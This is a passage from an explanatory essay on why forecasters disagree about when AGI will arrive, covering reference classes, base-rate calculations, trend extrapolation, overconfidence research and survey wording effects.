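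The problem is less serious for someone who makes thousands of predictions, since they can check them against the results and correct them. Statistical tools can do a lot to reduce the problem in that situation but can't solve it for an individual case, according to *Resolving the reference class problem at scale*, and the arrival of AGI is an individual case.

### Inside and outside views

The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky showed why people should look for a reference class. In the 1970s Kahneman led a team writing a school textbook on decision making. He asked everyone to write down how long the book would take, and the guesses ranged from a year and a half to two and a half years. He then asked one member, the curriculum expert Seymour Fox, how similar teams had done. Fox recalled that about 40% had never finished and that the rest had taken seven to ten years. Fox thought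 this team was slightly below average, but he had just guessed about two years like everyone else, and the book ended up taking eight years.

The team's guesses came from an inside view, which uses the details of the case at hand. Fox's second answer came from an outside view, which uses the results of similar cases. In a 1979 paper, Kahneman and Tversky suggested a way to combine the two:

corrected estimate = class average + r × (intuitive estimate − class average)

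Here r measures how well the expert can predict cases of this kind, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (perfectly). In their example, an editor expects a book to sell 12,000 copies, similar books sell 4,000 on average, and r is 0.6. The corrected estimate is 8,800 copies.

An editor can work out r from books they have already published, but an AI expert has no earlier AGIs to check their intuition against. Other experts may also disagree with the class average that the AI expert uses.

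### General-purpose technologies

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare AI with electricity and the internet. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, they predict that AI will transform the economy over decades. A "normal" technology in their sense can still have major effects, and Narayanan put AI's on the scale of the Industrial Revolution in a conference talk, *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026).

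The essay *AI as Normal Technology* divides the spread of a technology into four stages. Researchers invent methods, companies turn the methods into products, people learn to use the products, and organizations and laws then change to suit them. In slides based on the essay, Narayanan gives programming as an example. Language models are the invention, and an AI code editor is the product. Early adopters use the editor to make simple apps, and the last stage might be software tailored to each person.

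The last stage is often the slowest. Factory owners gained little by replacing a steam engine with an electric motor. The big improvements came decades later, after they had redesigned their factories around many small motors. Narayanan and Kapoor point out in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, that air traffic control still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology, even though the cost of not modernizing is enormous. Better AI wouldn't remove obstacles like these. So Narayanan and Kapoor told readers disappointed by OpenAI's GPT-5 in 2025 that a weak model was no more reason to accept their view than a breakthrough would be to reject it.

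People who accept this class still disagree about what belongs in it. A popular chart shows ChatGPT reaching 100 million users in about two months, far faster than earlier services. Narayanan and Kapoor object that the chart compares ChatGPT with social networks, which are of little use until other people join, with Spotify, which at first required an invitation, and with Netflix, which charged a subscription. They prefer to look at how much people use AI and for what. Almost a year after ChatGPT first offered "thinking" models, fewer than 1% of its users chose one on a given day. These figures are from 2025 and measure product adoption, which may change faster than how companies organize work.

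*AI is not normal technology* makes the more basic objection that gradual early effects don't show that AI is continuous with past technologies. Slow and fast processes can look alike at the start, so we can't tell from a quiet first few years which class AI belongs to.

Narayanan and Kapoor have also said when the comparison might fail, which makes their position easier to test than a bare analogy with electricity. The main threat to the comparison is recursive self-improvement, in which AI does the research that produces better AI. In 2025 they thought that obstacles in the outside world would limit AI's effects even then, though they admitted in a footnote that self-improvement would make their thesis more likely to be wrong. By July 2026 Narayanan was defending the comparison "unless and until" there is a discontinuity of this kind. In November, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026),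 in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, announced a research organization whose work will include measuring progress toward self-improvement. In their first test, expert reviewers rejected the research papers that AI agents had written.

### Past accelerations of growth

Clancy and Besiroglu's 2023 debate in Asterisk was largely about how much history to consider. They asked whether economic growth would become explosive if AI could do most or all of the tasks people do. They defined explosive growth as at least ten times the past century's average annual rate, sustained for at least a decade. Besiroglu gave this a 65% chance and Clancy 10–20%.

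Besiroglu looked back about 10,000 years. Growth probably sped up greatly after people began to farm, and it did so again with the Industrial Revolution. Several East Asian economies have also grown by more than 10% a year while catching up with richer countries. Clancy accepted these facts but gave more weight to the last century in the United States, when output per person grew by about 2% a year with no visible jump from electricity, the chemical industry or computers.

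Besiroglu preferred the longer history because he thought AI could restore the feedback that once made growth accelerate. A new idea can help everyone at once, so a larger population that has more ideas makes each of its members richer. For most of history, the extra output then supported a still larger population. This stopped when economies began to grow faster than people could have children. Electricity and computers didn't change that, because neither could fully replace a person. AI that could do everything a worker does would in effect let companies manufacture more workers, so extra output would again lead to more workers and more ideas.

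Clancy replied with a simple model in which inventing new technologies takes many different tasks, and people can't skip any of them. Each year machines take over 1% of the tasks, and the people who did them move to the rest. But inventing also gets harder, so each task needs 1% more hours. The two effects cancel and growth stays at 2%. Automation can therefore continue for 100 years without speeding up growth, as it did in the twentieth century. In this model, growth explodes only if automation becomes much faster or reaches every task. Besiroglu expects AI to bring about one or the other, since companies can increase computing power far faster than they can train engineers.

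Even experts who agree on a reference class can get different base rates from it. Two great accelerations in 10,000 years imply a chance of about 1 in 5,000 per year. In *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, a 2021 report for Open Philanthropy, Davidson also assumed two such transformations but made the chance in each year proportional to that year's technological progress. Because progress has been much faster recently, this gives about 1 in 130 for a modern year, nearly 40 times as high. Davidson used this figure as an upper limit on the annual chance of AGI.

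### The arrival of a more intelligent species

Other people think no technology is a good comparison for AI. The Ezra Klein Show's *Intelligence Isn't Power* (2026), an interview with Narayanan, raises the possibility that AI is a new species, one that will change society so completely that analogies with past technologies fail.

In the 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom compared humanity's possible future to the situation of gorillas. Other animals are stronger than humans or have sharper claws, but humans dominate the planet because of a fairly modest advantage in intelligence. As a result, the fate of gorillas now depends more on humans than on gorillas. If humans build machines much more intelligent than themselves, the fate of humans might depend on the machines in the same way.

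Only one species has ever gained this kind of advantage, so the class can't supply a useful base rate. It also can't be used to estimate when AI will reach that level. Defenders can reply that the class has the feature that matters most, because electricity can't make plans or run a company, and an AI system that does both is more like a person than a power station.

Narayanan and Kapoor attribute humans' advantage to their mastery of tools rather than their biology, and they count AI among those tools. They argue that better AI also makes people more capable, so comparing AI with an unaided human brain is misleading.

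### Counting years of failure

Some forecasters have tried to calculate a base rate for AGI directly. The simplest method is the rule of succession, which Pierre-Simon Laplace used to estimate the chance that the sun will rise tomorrow. Its assumptions are that every attempt has the same unknown chance of success and that, before the first attempt, all values from 0 to 100% seem equally likely. After n failures in a row, the chance that the next attempt succeeds is then 1/(n + 2).

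AI research is usually dated from a workshop at Dartmouth College in 1956, so by 2026 researchers had tried for 70 years without producing AGI. If each year is one attempt, the chance of failing for another ten years is

71/72 × 72/73 × … × 80/81 = 71/81 ≈ 88%

which leaves about a 12% chance of AGI in the next ten years.

Davidson used a similar calculation in 2021 as a starting point and got a 20% chance of AGI by 2036, but thought the rule was far too optimistic. It gives the first attempt a 1/2 chance of success, so someone using it in 1956 would have given AGI a 50% chance in the first year and 91% in the first decade. Ambitious research projects hardly ever succeed that quickly.

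Davidson therefore replaced 1/2 with a lower first-year chance, 1/N. In Davidson's preferred version, the chance of success within the next m years, after n years of failure, is

m / (N − 1 + n + m)

Laplace's rule is the case where N is 2. With Davidson's central choice of 1/300, the chance over the next ten years is 10/379, or 2.6%. It would be 5.6% with 1/100 and 0.9% with 1/1000.

Davidson chose N using several reference classes. One was ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field was trying to build. Davidson listed 11 successes, which took a median of 75 years, and adjusted for having listed only successes. Another was famous mathematical conjectures, which had about a 1 in 170 chance of being solved in a given year. Davidson also reasoned that researchers in 2020 were trying to build about ten transformative technologies, and that it would be absurd to expect several of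 them within a decade.

The answer also depends on what counts as an attempt. If AGI takes a certain amount of work or computing power rather than a certain number of years, a decade of rapid investment contains more attempts than an ordinary decade. Suppose that the computing power used to train the largest AI systems has doubled 70 times since 1956 (an invented round number), and that each doubling counts as one attempt. If it keeps doubling every six months, as Besiroglu said it had in the decade before 2023, the next ten years will contain 20 attempts, and Laplace's rule gives a 22% chance of AGI (1 − 71/91). If it slows to one doubling every two years, there will be only five attempts, and the chance is 7%.

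Davidson's own estimates, made in 2021, show the same pattern. They give the chance of AGI by the end of 2036, where AGI means programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost:

| What counts as an attempt | Low first chance | Central | High | High, counting from 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A calendar year | 1% | 4% | 9% | 12% |
| Growth in total research work | 2% | 8% | 15% | 25% |
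| Growth in computing power | 2% | 15% | 22% | 28% |

The last column starts the count in about 2000, when computing power comparable to a human brain's first became affordable. Starting later leaves fewer failures to count against AGI. With Laplace's rule, this change raises the 20% figure to 43%, while starting in 1800 lowers it to 7%. The start date matters much less if the first-year chance is low. If that chance is 1/300, moving the start from 1956 to 2000 raises the answer only from 4.2% to 4.8%.

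Davidson's overall estimate was 8%, with a plausible range from 1% to 18%. The estimate was meant for someone who went into isolation in 1956 and had since learned only how much effort went into AI and that AGI did not yet exist. In 2021, Davidson thought that ignoring all other evidence made the near-term estimates too high, because the best systems were still far from AGI. An expert who used the method in 2026 would also be ignoring everything AI systems have learned to do since 2021.

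In a comment on the summary *Grokking semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, one reader objected that nobody can say what a "first trial" at building AGI is, let alone give it a probability. Davidson's defense is that the trials are only a convenience, because the formula also describes a belief about how much total effort AGI will take. A first-year chance of 1/300, for example, means an even chance that AGI takes more than 299 years. People can judge whether that is reasonable without thinking of each year as a lottery draw. But starting from such a low chance also means that 70 years of failure have little influence on the estimate. In Davidson's framework, anyone who gives AGI less than about a 5% chance by 2036 must have expected, before research began, that it would take hundreds or thousands of years.

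### Two trends from one series

Extending a trend also means choosing past cases, because a forecaster has to decide how far back to go. This choice can matter a lot when forecasting METR's time horizon. Suppose, for illustration, that the best AI in April 2026 could complete software tasks that take a person 1.5 hours with an 80% success rate. The forecast of when AI will reach 167 hours, or a working month, would then depend on how far back the forecaster starts the trend.

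Going from 1.5 to 167 hours takes about 6.8 doublings (log₂(167/1.5)). If the 80% horizon doubles every seven months, the rate METR found for the 50% horizon since 2019, that will take about 48 months, until April 2030.

In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) put more weight on models released since 2024, whose horizons had grown faster. Daniel Kokotajlo's median estimate of the current doubling time was four months and Eli Lifland's was 4.5, both down from 5.5 months in their previous forecast. At four months per doubling, the horizon reaches a working month after about 27 months, in July 2028.

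The choice of trend therefore moves the date by almost two years. An error in the starting figure would matter less. If the true horizon were 3 hours instead of 1.5, the date would move by only one doubling time, or four to seven months. The longer trend includes more models, so one unusual release affects it less, but some of those models come from a time when companies built AI differently. The recent trend avoids that problem but depends on fewer models. Neither choice is clearly a mistake, and forecasters who expect a slowdown or an acceleration have reasons to reject both.

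Experts can also extrapolate from different data series. Besiroglu pointed out that the computing power used to train AI had increased about 100-million-fold in a decade. Clancy answered that economic growth had not accelerated in that time. Both trends are real, but an expert who extrapolates from one will expect a very different decade from an expert who extrapolates from the other.

### Whether some classes are better than others

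Reichenbach advised choosing a reference class that is both narrow and well documented, but for AGI these aims conflict. Davidson had the best data for mathematical conjectures but thought them the least informative comparison, because proving a theorem is not much like building AGI. Transformative technologies are a closer match, but there are few of them, and perhaps none had effects as large as AGI would have.

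Forecasters can better choose among past cases by checking whether they share the causes that will produce the outcome. Hospitals have to retrain staff and satisfy regulators before they can rely on a new technology, whether an X-ray machine or an AI system, so their adoption of past technologies is a good guide to how fast they will adopt AI. An AI company's recent progress is a better guide than those technologies to how fast it will improve its own models, because it can start using a better research tool without waiting for anyone else to reorganize.

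Applying this test requires an opinion about causes, however. Clancy and Besiroglu knew the same economic history but disagreed about whether AI would act like a larger population or like another round of automation, and this determined which part of that history each of them trusted. When experts can give such reasons, their choice of base rate follows from how they think the economy works, so arguing about the base rate alone won't do much to resolve their disagreement.

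Experts sometimes don't give reasons for the base rate or trend they choose. Kokotajlo complained in a 2021 essay, "Taboo 'Outside View'", that people used "outside view" to mean reference classes, trend lines, expert opinion and the feeling that a prediction sounds weird. There is good evidence that careful use of reference classes improves forecasts, but this doesn't show that the other methods do. The term can also make a personal preference seem objective. A skeptic who says "the outside view is that new technologies spread slowly" and a worried expert who says "the outside view is that smarter species take over" have each picked a comparison that supports what they already thought.

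A common reply is to use several reference classes instead of defending one. A simple mathematical argument supports this. If one class gives an event a 10% chance and another gives it 50%, their average is a forecast of 30%. If the event doesn't happen, the two classes get Brier scores (lower is better) of 0.01 and 0.25, which average 0.13, while the 30% forecast scores 0.09. If it does happen, their scores average 0.53 and the 30% forecast scores 0.49. The combined forecast beats their average score by 0.04 in both cases, and an averaged forecast never does worse than the average score. But it can do worse than the better of the two classes, so someone who knows which class is right should use that one.

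Combining classes also lets a forecaster adjust the weight on each class as years pass without AGI. Suppose someone gives equal weight to a first-year chance of 1/50 and one of 1/300. After 70 years without AGI, the weight on 1/50 should fall to about 34%, because that class made such a long wait less likely. The chance of AGI in the next ten years is then 4.4%, compared with 5.2% if the weights had stayed equal. Davidson combined models in this way but chose the initial weights by intuition, so a critic could say that the method replaces an argument about which class to use with one about how much weight each deserves. That is still some progress, because forecasters have to state their weights openly, including any weight of zero.

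Narayanan and Kapoor warn against looking for a middle ground between their position and the *AI 2027* scenario, because each is a connected set of beliefs about causes and a mixture might contradict itself. This is a problem for someone who wants to describe a single future, but a forecaster can still give each view a probability. Averaging the resulting dates can be misleading, though. Someone who thinks AI will transform the economy in either 2030 or 2070, with equal chances, has an average date of 2050, a year in which they don't expect it to happen.

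There is some evidence that these choices affect published forecasts. According to Sarma and colleagues, prediction markets and models based on computing power gave central estimates in the 2030s, while a large survey of AI researchers gave a median of 2047. The definitions of AGI also differed, so the gap can't be due to method alone.

Kokotajlo and Lifland are a more controlled comparison because they work together and use the same data. In April 2026, their estimates of the current doubling time differed by half a month. Kokotajlo's median requirement for AI that could replace a company's software engineers was a horizon of one working year. A horizon of 1.5 hours must double about 10.4 times to reach that, so the half-month difference adds only about five months. But their median dates for such AI were two years apart, mid-2028 for Kokotajlo and mid-2030 for Lifland. Although their model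 is more complicated than a simple extrapolation, most of that gap must come from something other than the doubling time.

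## The view that experts differ in how readily they commit to a prediction

Kokotajlo and Lifland differ by two years, but both are willing to publish a date. Other experts who have seen the same data give only a very wide range, or no number at all. Even two people who agree on the prior, the base rate and the strength of the evidence can publish different forecasts, one saying 90% and the other 65%. They disagree mainly about how far to trust their own judgment and how to report it, rather than about AI.

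### Three kinds of overconfidence

Moore and Healy, in *The Trouble With Overconfidence* (2008), point out that psychologists have used "overconfidence" for three errors. Overestimation is thinking you did better than you did, such as believing you got five quiz questions right when you got three. Overplacement is overrating how well you did compared with other people. Overprecision makes a forecaster's range too narrow.

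To measure all three, Moore and Healy gave 82 students 18 trivia quizzes of ten questions each. Before each quiz, the students assigned a probability to every score they might get. They did so again after the quiz but before seeing the answers, and they also guessed the score of a randomly chosen earlier participant. A proper scoring rule determined part of their pay. The 90% ranges that Moore and Healy calculated from these probabilities contained the true score only 73% of the time. The figure was 55% for guesses made before the quiz and 86% for those made just after it.

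The other two errors depended on how hard the quiz was. After hard quizzes, students overestimated their scores but underestimated how well they had done compared with others. After easy ones, they made the opposite mistakes. Moore and Healy explain this with Bayes' rule. People who are unsure how they did should guess a score between their impression and what they expected beforehand, and they should rely even more on their expectations when guessing someone else's score. Some apparent overconfidence is therefore reasonable, but this theory doesn't explain overprecision.

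The students had some sense of their own ignorance, since those who gave wider ranges tended to make bigger errors. *Overconfidence in probability distributions*, by Soll, Palley and colleagues, says that people know they lack knowledge but don't know how to allow for it in their probabilities. In some studies, ranges that were meant to have a 90% chance of containing the truth did so only half the time.

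If some people are overprecise about everything, we could expect the same experts to give narrow ranges on every AI question. In *Is overconfidence an individual difference?*, Li, Hale and Moore (2025) had 381 baseball fans predict games, solve visual puzzles and guess people's weights from photographs. Overprecision on one task correlated at about 0.7 with overprecision on another, compared with only about 0.1 for the other two kinds of overconfidence. But in another of their experiments, people expressed certainty about a single estimate in four ways, including a bet and a 90% range, and the four measures correlated at only 0.11 on average. Someone who bets boldly on AGI may therefore still give a wide range of dates.

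In *Individual differences in overconfidence*, Lawson, Larrick and Soll (2026) are more convinced that overconfidence is a stable trait, and find that its three forms share a common core. The two teams disagree least about overprecision, the form that matters most for forecasts of AI.

### Hedgehogs and foxes

The best-known study of experts' confidence is the psychologist Philip Tetlock's *Expert Political Judgment*, a 2005 book based on nearly two decades of forecasts. Tetlock recruited 284 people whose work involved political or economic forecasting and collected about 28,000 predictions from them. In a typical question, described in Collins's *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*, experts gave probabilities that a government would lose, keep or strengthen its position at the next election. WNYC Studios' *The Guessing Game* gives a figure of more than 82,000 predictions, which is roughly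 the total if the probabilities for three possible outcomes are counted separately.

In *Wharton's Philip Tetlock discusses his book, 'Expert Political Judgment'* (Knowledge at Wharton), Tetlock says his main finding was that when experts were 90% confident something would happen, it happened about 70% of the time. Their accuracy depended little on their politics or qualifications and more on their style of thinking. Tetlock called experts who apply one big idea everywhere hedgehogs, and those who combine many smaller ideas foxes. In Cato Unbound's *About this Issue* (2011), Dan Gardner and Tetlock write that hedgehogs were far more likely to call something "certain" or "impossible", and preferred "moreover" to "however". Foxes did modestly better than chance, while hedgehogs did worse than someone who gave every outcome the same probability.

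Some hedgehogs said they had made "the right mistake", because a false alarm is better than a missed danger, but foxes still scored better when Tetlock adjusted the scoring to allow for this. In Cato Unbound's *Designing Fair Tests for the Hedgehogs* (2011), Robin Hanson reports an objection by the economist John Cochrane, who thinks hedgehogs are good at conditional forecasts, such as how a large stimulus would affect GDP. An economist with one strong theory of bottlenecks might likewise be bad at predicting when AGI will arrive but good at predicting how it would affect growth.

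Hedgehogs are also more useful in groups. According to Collins, the average hedgehog forecast was about as accurate as the average fox forecast, and it beat 95% of individual hedgehogs. Their big ideas led them to err in different directions, and many of these errors canceled out. The average forecast of a panel of bold AI experts could be fairly accurate for the same reason, as long as they did not all share one big idea.

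Tetlock rejects the common reading of the book as proof that experts predict no better than chimpanzees throwing darts. He does so in a later paper with Karvetski and colleagues, *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, written up in 2022 and 2023. They also scored predictions made in 1988 and 1997 that looked up to 25 years ahead. Specialists beat generalists at predicting which countries would acquire nuclear weapons, but not at predicting changes to borders. The samples were small and the forecasters had little time to think. Few other studies have scored forecasts over periods as long as those many AGI forecasts cover, but the researchers deliberately chose things that change slowly, whereas AI changes quickly.

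A larger study supports the idea that thinking style matters. Mellers, Stone and colleagues (2015), in *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*, followed 743 volunteers who forecast 199 world events over two years. The more accurate forecasters tended to update their forecasts more often and to be more open-minded, a trait the researchers consider closely related to being a fox.

Hedgehogs can be on either side of the AI debate. Tetlock says they can be "boomsters" or "doomsters", and a skeptic who thinks every technology spreads slowly has one big idea just as much as someone who thinks every trend will continue.

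### Updating too little

Experts also differ in how much they change their confidence when new evidence arrives. In 1968 the psychologist Ward Edwards described an experiment with two bags of poker chips. One bag is 70% red and 30% blue, and the other is the reverse. Someone picks a bag at random and draws 12 chips, putting each one back, and gets eight red and four blue. Most people say the chance that it is the mostly red bag is 70–80%. Each of the four extra red chips multiplies the odds by 7/3, so the odds are (7/3)⁴, or about 30 to 1, and the correct answer is 97%. Edwards called the tendency to revise estimates too little "conservatism".

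Tetlock found a similar difference in how experts revised their predictions after events surprised them. According to Collins, foxes moved about 59% of the distance that Bayes' rule required given their earlier answers, and hedgehogs only 19%. If both had started at 40% and should have moved to 60%, the fox would be at about 52% and the hedgehog at 44%. They would disagree by eight points even though they had the same prior and had agreed beforehand on what the evidence would mean.

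People can also update too much. The economists Ned Augenblick and Matthew Rabin reported in 2021 that most participants in a large forecasting tournament changed their probabilities more than their starting points could justify. Participants read the news and revised their forecasts repeatedly, which may encourage overreaction. AI experts who follow every new model could overreact in the same way, while colleagues who review progress once a year could update too little.

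### Turning a hunch into a forecast

Much of the AI debate uses words instead of numbers, and people read the same words very differently. In 1951, US intelligence analysts wrote that an attack on Yugoslavia that year was a "serious possibility". One of them, Sherman Kent, meant that the odds were about 65 to 35 in favor, but a State Department official took the phrase to mean something much less likely. When Kent asked the colleagues who had agreed to the wording what odds they had meant, their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

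Asking for numbers removes this ambiguity but introduces others. Tetlock and colleagues suggest that many people first form an impression of how strongly events are pushing toward an outcome, and such an impression has no obvious place on a scale from 0 to 100%. It also doesn't tell them how much to raise the probability when the deadline is later. If an event has the same independent chance f of happening each year, its chance of happening within T years is

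1 − (1 − f)^T

Suppose three experts all think AGI has a 5% chance of arriving in any given year if it hasn't already. Asked about the next ten years, an expert who compounds the yearly chances will say about 40%, one who adds them up will say 50%, and one who sticks to the original figure will say 5%. An interviewer would mistake this difference in arithmetic for a large disagreement about AI.

### Rewards, reputations and motives

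Experts may also have reasons to report something other than what they believe. Suppose an adviser would get four times as much blame for missing a real danger as for raising a false alarm. To minimize expected blame, the adviser should raise the alarm whenever they think the danger is more than 20% likely. For a scientist whose colleagues punish false alarms four times as harshly as missed dangers, the threshold is 80%. If both think the danger is 50% likely, only the adviser will raise the alarm.

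Tetlock and colleagues expected specialists to feel opposing pressures. Experts on nuclear proliferation, for example, gain importance if proliferation looks likely, but they lose credibility if they raise too many false alarms. The media mostly reward boldness. In the Wharton interview, Tetlock imagines a producer choosing between a guest who confidently predicts a coup in Saudi Arabia and one who explains why things will probably stay as they are.

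In 1999 the economists David Laster, Paul Bennett and In Sun Geoum showed that rewards can produce disagreement even among people with identical information. In their model, employers value the publicity they get when their forecaster is the most accurate. To see why this spreads forecasts out, suppose ten people all have a median of 2050 for AGI, and whoever names the closest year wins a prize. If they all say 2050, they split the prize ten ways. But someone who says 2051 wins all of it if AGI arrives in 2051 or later, which has nearly a 50% chance. Laster and colleagues found support for their model in 20 years of US growth forecasts. The forecasters who strayed furthest from the consensus tended to be in industries where publicity was worth the most.

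Motives can also affect what people sincerely believe. Kumar, Themelis and colleagues, from a philosophy and psychology lab at Boston University, argued in a 2026 essay that this happens on both sides of the AI debate. They suggest that AI executives, who benefit if others believe their predictions, have come to believe the hype themselves. They also argue that writers, artists and academics accept weak arguments against AI because they feel it threatens their income and status. They quote the psychologist Paul Bloom, who compared asking academics about ChatGPT to asking taxi drivers about Uber. Kumar and colleagues add that a motive doesn't refute an argument, and that the critics often know a great deal about the institutions AI is changing. They give examples but don't measure how much of the disagreement comes from motivated reasoning.

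Nearly all the evidence on overprecision, hedgehogs, updating and incentives comes from studies of students, sports fans, political experts and economic forecasters, so applying it to AI experts is an inference. The closest finding about AI comes from a METR trial that Sarma and colleagues describe, in which experienced programmers thought early-2025 AI tools had made them 20% faster when the tools had made them 19% slower. The programmers were judging their own past work rather than making a forecast, and the tools are now obsolete. LEAP's panelists reported their uncertainty as ranges, but nobody can yet check whether their ranges for AGI are too narrow.

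### Distrust of long arguments

Some experts hesitate because the case for rapid progress has many steps. Suppose an argument that AGI is near has five steps that must all hold. An expert who gives each step a 95% chance, assuming the earlier ones hold, gives all five together a 77% chance. One who gives each step 80% gives all five only 33%. Both would call every step likely, so they might discuss the argument at length without finding a step they disagree about.

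An expert may also distrust an argument even if they can't find a flaw in it. Scott Alexander, a blogger who later co-wrote *AI 2027*, once described reading books of fringe history and finding each one convincing, then finding the rebuttals just as convincing, then the replies to the rebuttals. Someone with this experience has good reason not to change their mind every time an argument seems sound. If a reader finds 80% of arguments for true claims convincing and 40% of arguments for false ones, being convinced should only double the odds they give a claim. Clancy's weak arguments about economic growth may look weak partly because a sensible reader discounts even an argument they can't answer.

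Breaking a claim into steps can make it seem less likely than it is. The conclusion may be true even if one step fails, because there is often another way to reach it. People may also forget that later steps often become more likely if the early ones turn out to be true.

Detailed scenarios can cause the opposite error. When Tetlock asked experts whether Canada would break up, their probabilities for the possible answers added up to 100%. When he split the question into many specific scenarios, the probabilities added up to 158% on average, and to 209% among the foxes, because each scenario seemed plausible once the experts had pictured it. The foxes then had to scale their answers back to 100%, and ended up no more accurate than the hedgehogs. A vivid story about AI could therefore make the people who are most willing to consider alternatives more confident in that story, though nobody has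 run this experiment on AI forecasts.

### Uncertainty and early arrival

People often treat caution about AI forecasts as a reason to expect AGI later. Suppose two experts both have a median of nine years. To describe their uncertainty we can use log-normal distributions, in which the logarithm of the waiting time follows a bell curve. The spread of that curve, σ, is 0.5 for the first expert and 1.2 for the second. The chance of arrival within t years is

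Φ(ln(t/9) / σ)

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. For three years, ln(3/9) is about −1.10. Dividing by 0.5 gives −2.2, and Φ(−2.2) is 1.4%. Dividing by 1.2 gives −0.92, and Φ(−0.92) is 18%.

| AGI arrives within | First expert (σ = 0.5) | Second expert (σ = 1.2) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 1.4% | 18% |
| 5 years | 12% | 31% |
| 9 years | 50% | 50% |
| 20 years | 94% | 75% |
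| 40 years | 99.9% | 89% |

The second expert, who is less certain, assigns AGI within three years 13 times the probability that the first expert does, and also considers a wait of more than 40 years far more likely. If a journalist asked for the average waiting time instead of the median, the second expert would seem more skeptical. The first expert's average is about 10 years, while the second's is more than 18 because the possibility of a very long wait raises it.

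Not knowing when AGI will come leaves room for early dates as well as late ones, so a skeptic who says "nobody knows when AGI will come" can't consistently add that "it certainly won't come this decade". To rule out an early date, the skeptic needs specific knowledge of the obstacles.

### Refusing to give a number

Some experts think the honest response to this much uncertainty is to give no number. In a 2024 essay, Narayanan and Kapoor argued that estimates of the risk that AI will cause human extinction are too unreliable to guide policy. We can estimate the risk of an asteroid strike from past impacts and physics, but AI has no suitable reference class and no comparable theory. That leaves personal judgment, which they described as feelings dressed up as numbers.

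A forecaster's good record on other questions is little help in judging their estimates of rare events, because scoring rules barely penalize errors in such estimates. If the true chance of a disaster is 0.1% and a forecaster says 1%, the error adds only 0.00008 to the expected Brier score, even though the estimate is ten times too high. Narayanan and Kapoor made this argument about extinction, and it is weaker for milestones in AI progress, where forecasters can check many smaller predictions along the way.

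Gardner and Tetlock tell a story to show how numbers can mislead. During the Second World War, the future Nobel laureate Kenneth Arrow found that the army's month-long weather forecasts were worthless. He was told that the commanding general already knew this but needed the forecasts "for planning purposes".

Philosophers have developed a compromise called imprecise credence, in which a person's degree of belief is a range of probabilities instead of a single one. A person's credence that a fair coin will land heads is exactly 50%, but their credence that AGI will arrive by 2045 might be the whole range from 10% to 80%, with no value favored over the others. This differs from a wide range of dates, which still implies an exact probability for each year.

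Elga objected in 2010 that imprecise credences can lead people to turn down free money. Suppose someone with the credence just described can take either or both of two bets:

- Bet A pays $15 if AGI has not arrived by 2045 and costs $10 if it has.
- Bet B pays $15 if AGI has arrived by 2045 and costs $10 if it has not.

Anyone who takes both bet A and bet B is certain to gain $5. But a person whose credence spans 10% to 80% has no clear reason to accept either bet, because A looks good and B looks bad at 10%, and the reverse is true at 80%. Refusing both therefore seems reasonable to that person. Defenders of imprecise credences can reply that a sensible person would consider the two bets together, but they then need a rule for decisions made years apart.

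The more practical reply is that people have to act anyway. Gardner and Tetlock give the example of deciding whether to build a skyscraper that can withstand a stronger earthquake. Whoever decides is in effect judging how likely such an earthquake is, even if they never write down a number. Sarma and colleagues recommend that governments prepare for plausible and serious AI scenarios without first agreeing on probabilities, as military planners already do for a crisis over Taiwan. But governments can't prepare for everything, so they still need a rough idea of which scenarios are likely enough to spend money on.

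Decisions usually require less precision than published forecasts. For someone who cares only about expected cost, a safety measure that costs $1 million and would prevent a $20 million loss is worth buying whenever the chance of that loss is above 5%. A person whose credence runs from 10% to 30% can buy it without choosing a number. If their range runs from 1% to 30%, they will have to decide which part of it to take seriously.

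## The view that experts are answering different questions

Two experts can both give exact probabilities and still be answering different questions. Suppose one gives AGI a 20% chance by 2035 and the other 60%. The first may be thinking of machines that can do any job, and the second of software that can do most office work. If this explained most of the disagreement, clearer questions would remove most of it. Surveys of AI researchers offer a way to check, because surveyors sometimes word the same question differently for similar groups of experts.

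### Tasks and occupations

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 2,778 researchers who had recently published at six leading AI conferences and journals. The answers date from autumn 2023, so the forecasts are out of date, but the survey also tested how the wording of questions affected answers.

The team asked 1,714 researchers when "high-level machine intelligence" would be feasible, meaning that unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. It asked 774 when "full automation of labor" would be feasible, meaning that machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply. In both cases, it told respondents to consider what would be possible, whether or not anyone adopted it.

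The combined forecast reached a 50% chance in 2047 for tasks and in 2116 for occupations. This is strange because occupations seem to consist of tasks, so machines that were better at every task should also be better at every job. The team assigned the questions at random, so the 69-year gap is unlikely to come from asking more skeptical people about occupations. The team also found gaps of more than 60 years in its 2016 and 2022 surveys.

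Grace and colleagues don't know the cause, but they suggest several possibilities. Only the question about tasks told people to assume that science would continue without major disruption. The people asked about occupations first had to say when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then to name a job that would be among the last to be automated. Thinking about hard cases may have made full automation seem further off. Some people may also have overlooked the instruction to ignore adoption. This is an easy mistake, and Sarma and colleagues make it in their summary of the survey for RAND when they write that full automation of labor "requires not just capability but also economic deployment".

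### Dates and probabilities

The team also varied the form of the answer. Half the respondents gave the number of years until a milestone would have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being feasible. The other half gave the chance that it would be feasible within periods such as 10, 20 and 40 years. For machines that can do every task, the first group's combined forecast reached 50% after 17 years and the second group's after 34.

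*How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) found the same pattern in the raw answers. The median respondent who gave dates put a 50% chance within 20 years, while the median respondent who gave probabilities put 30% within 20 years and 50% only within 40. Nobody knows which form of question produces more accurate answers. One possible reason for the gap is that people asked for the year when a milestone becomes 90% likely have to name a year even if they doubt the milestone will ever come, while people asked for probabilities can give a low number.

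The widely quoted date of 2047 comes from weighting both forms equally, so it is a compromise between two different sets of answers. Adamczewski instead pooled the questions on tasks and occupations and took the median response rather than averaging everyone's probabilities, which gave a 20% chance by 2048, 50% by 2073 and 80% by 2103. The same survey therefore supports a headline date of 2047, 2073 or 2116. Adamczewski also found that the forecast for tasks had received far more publicity than the one for occupations.

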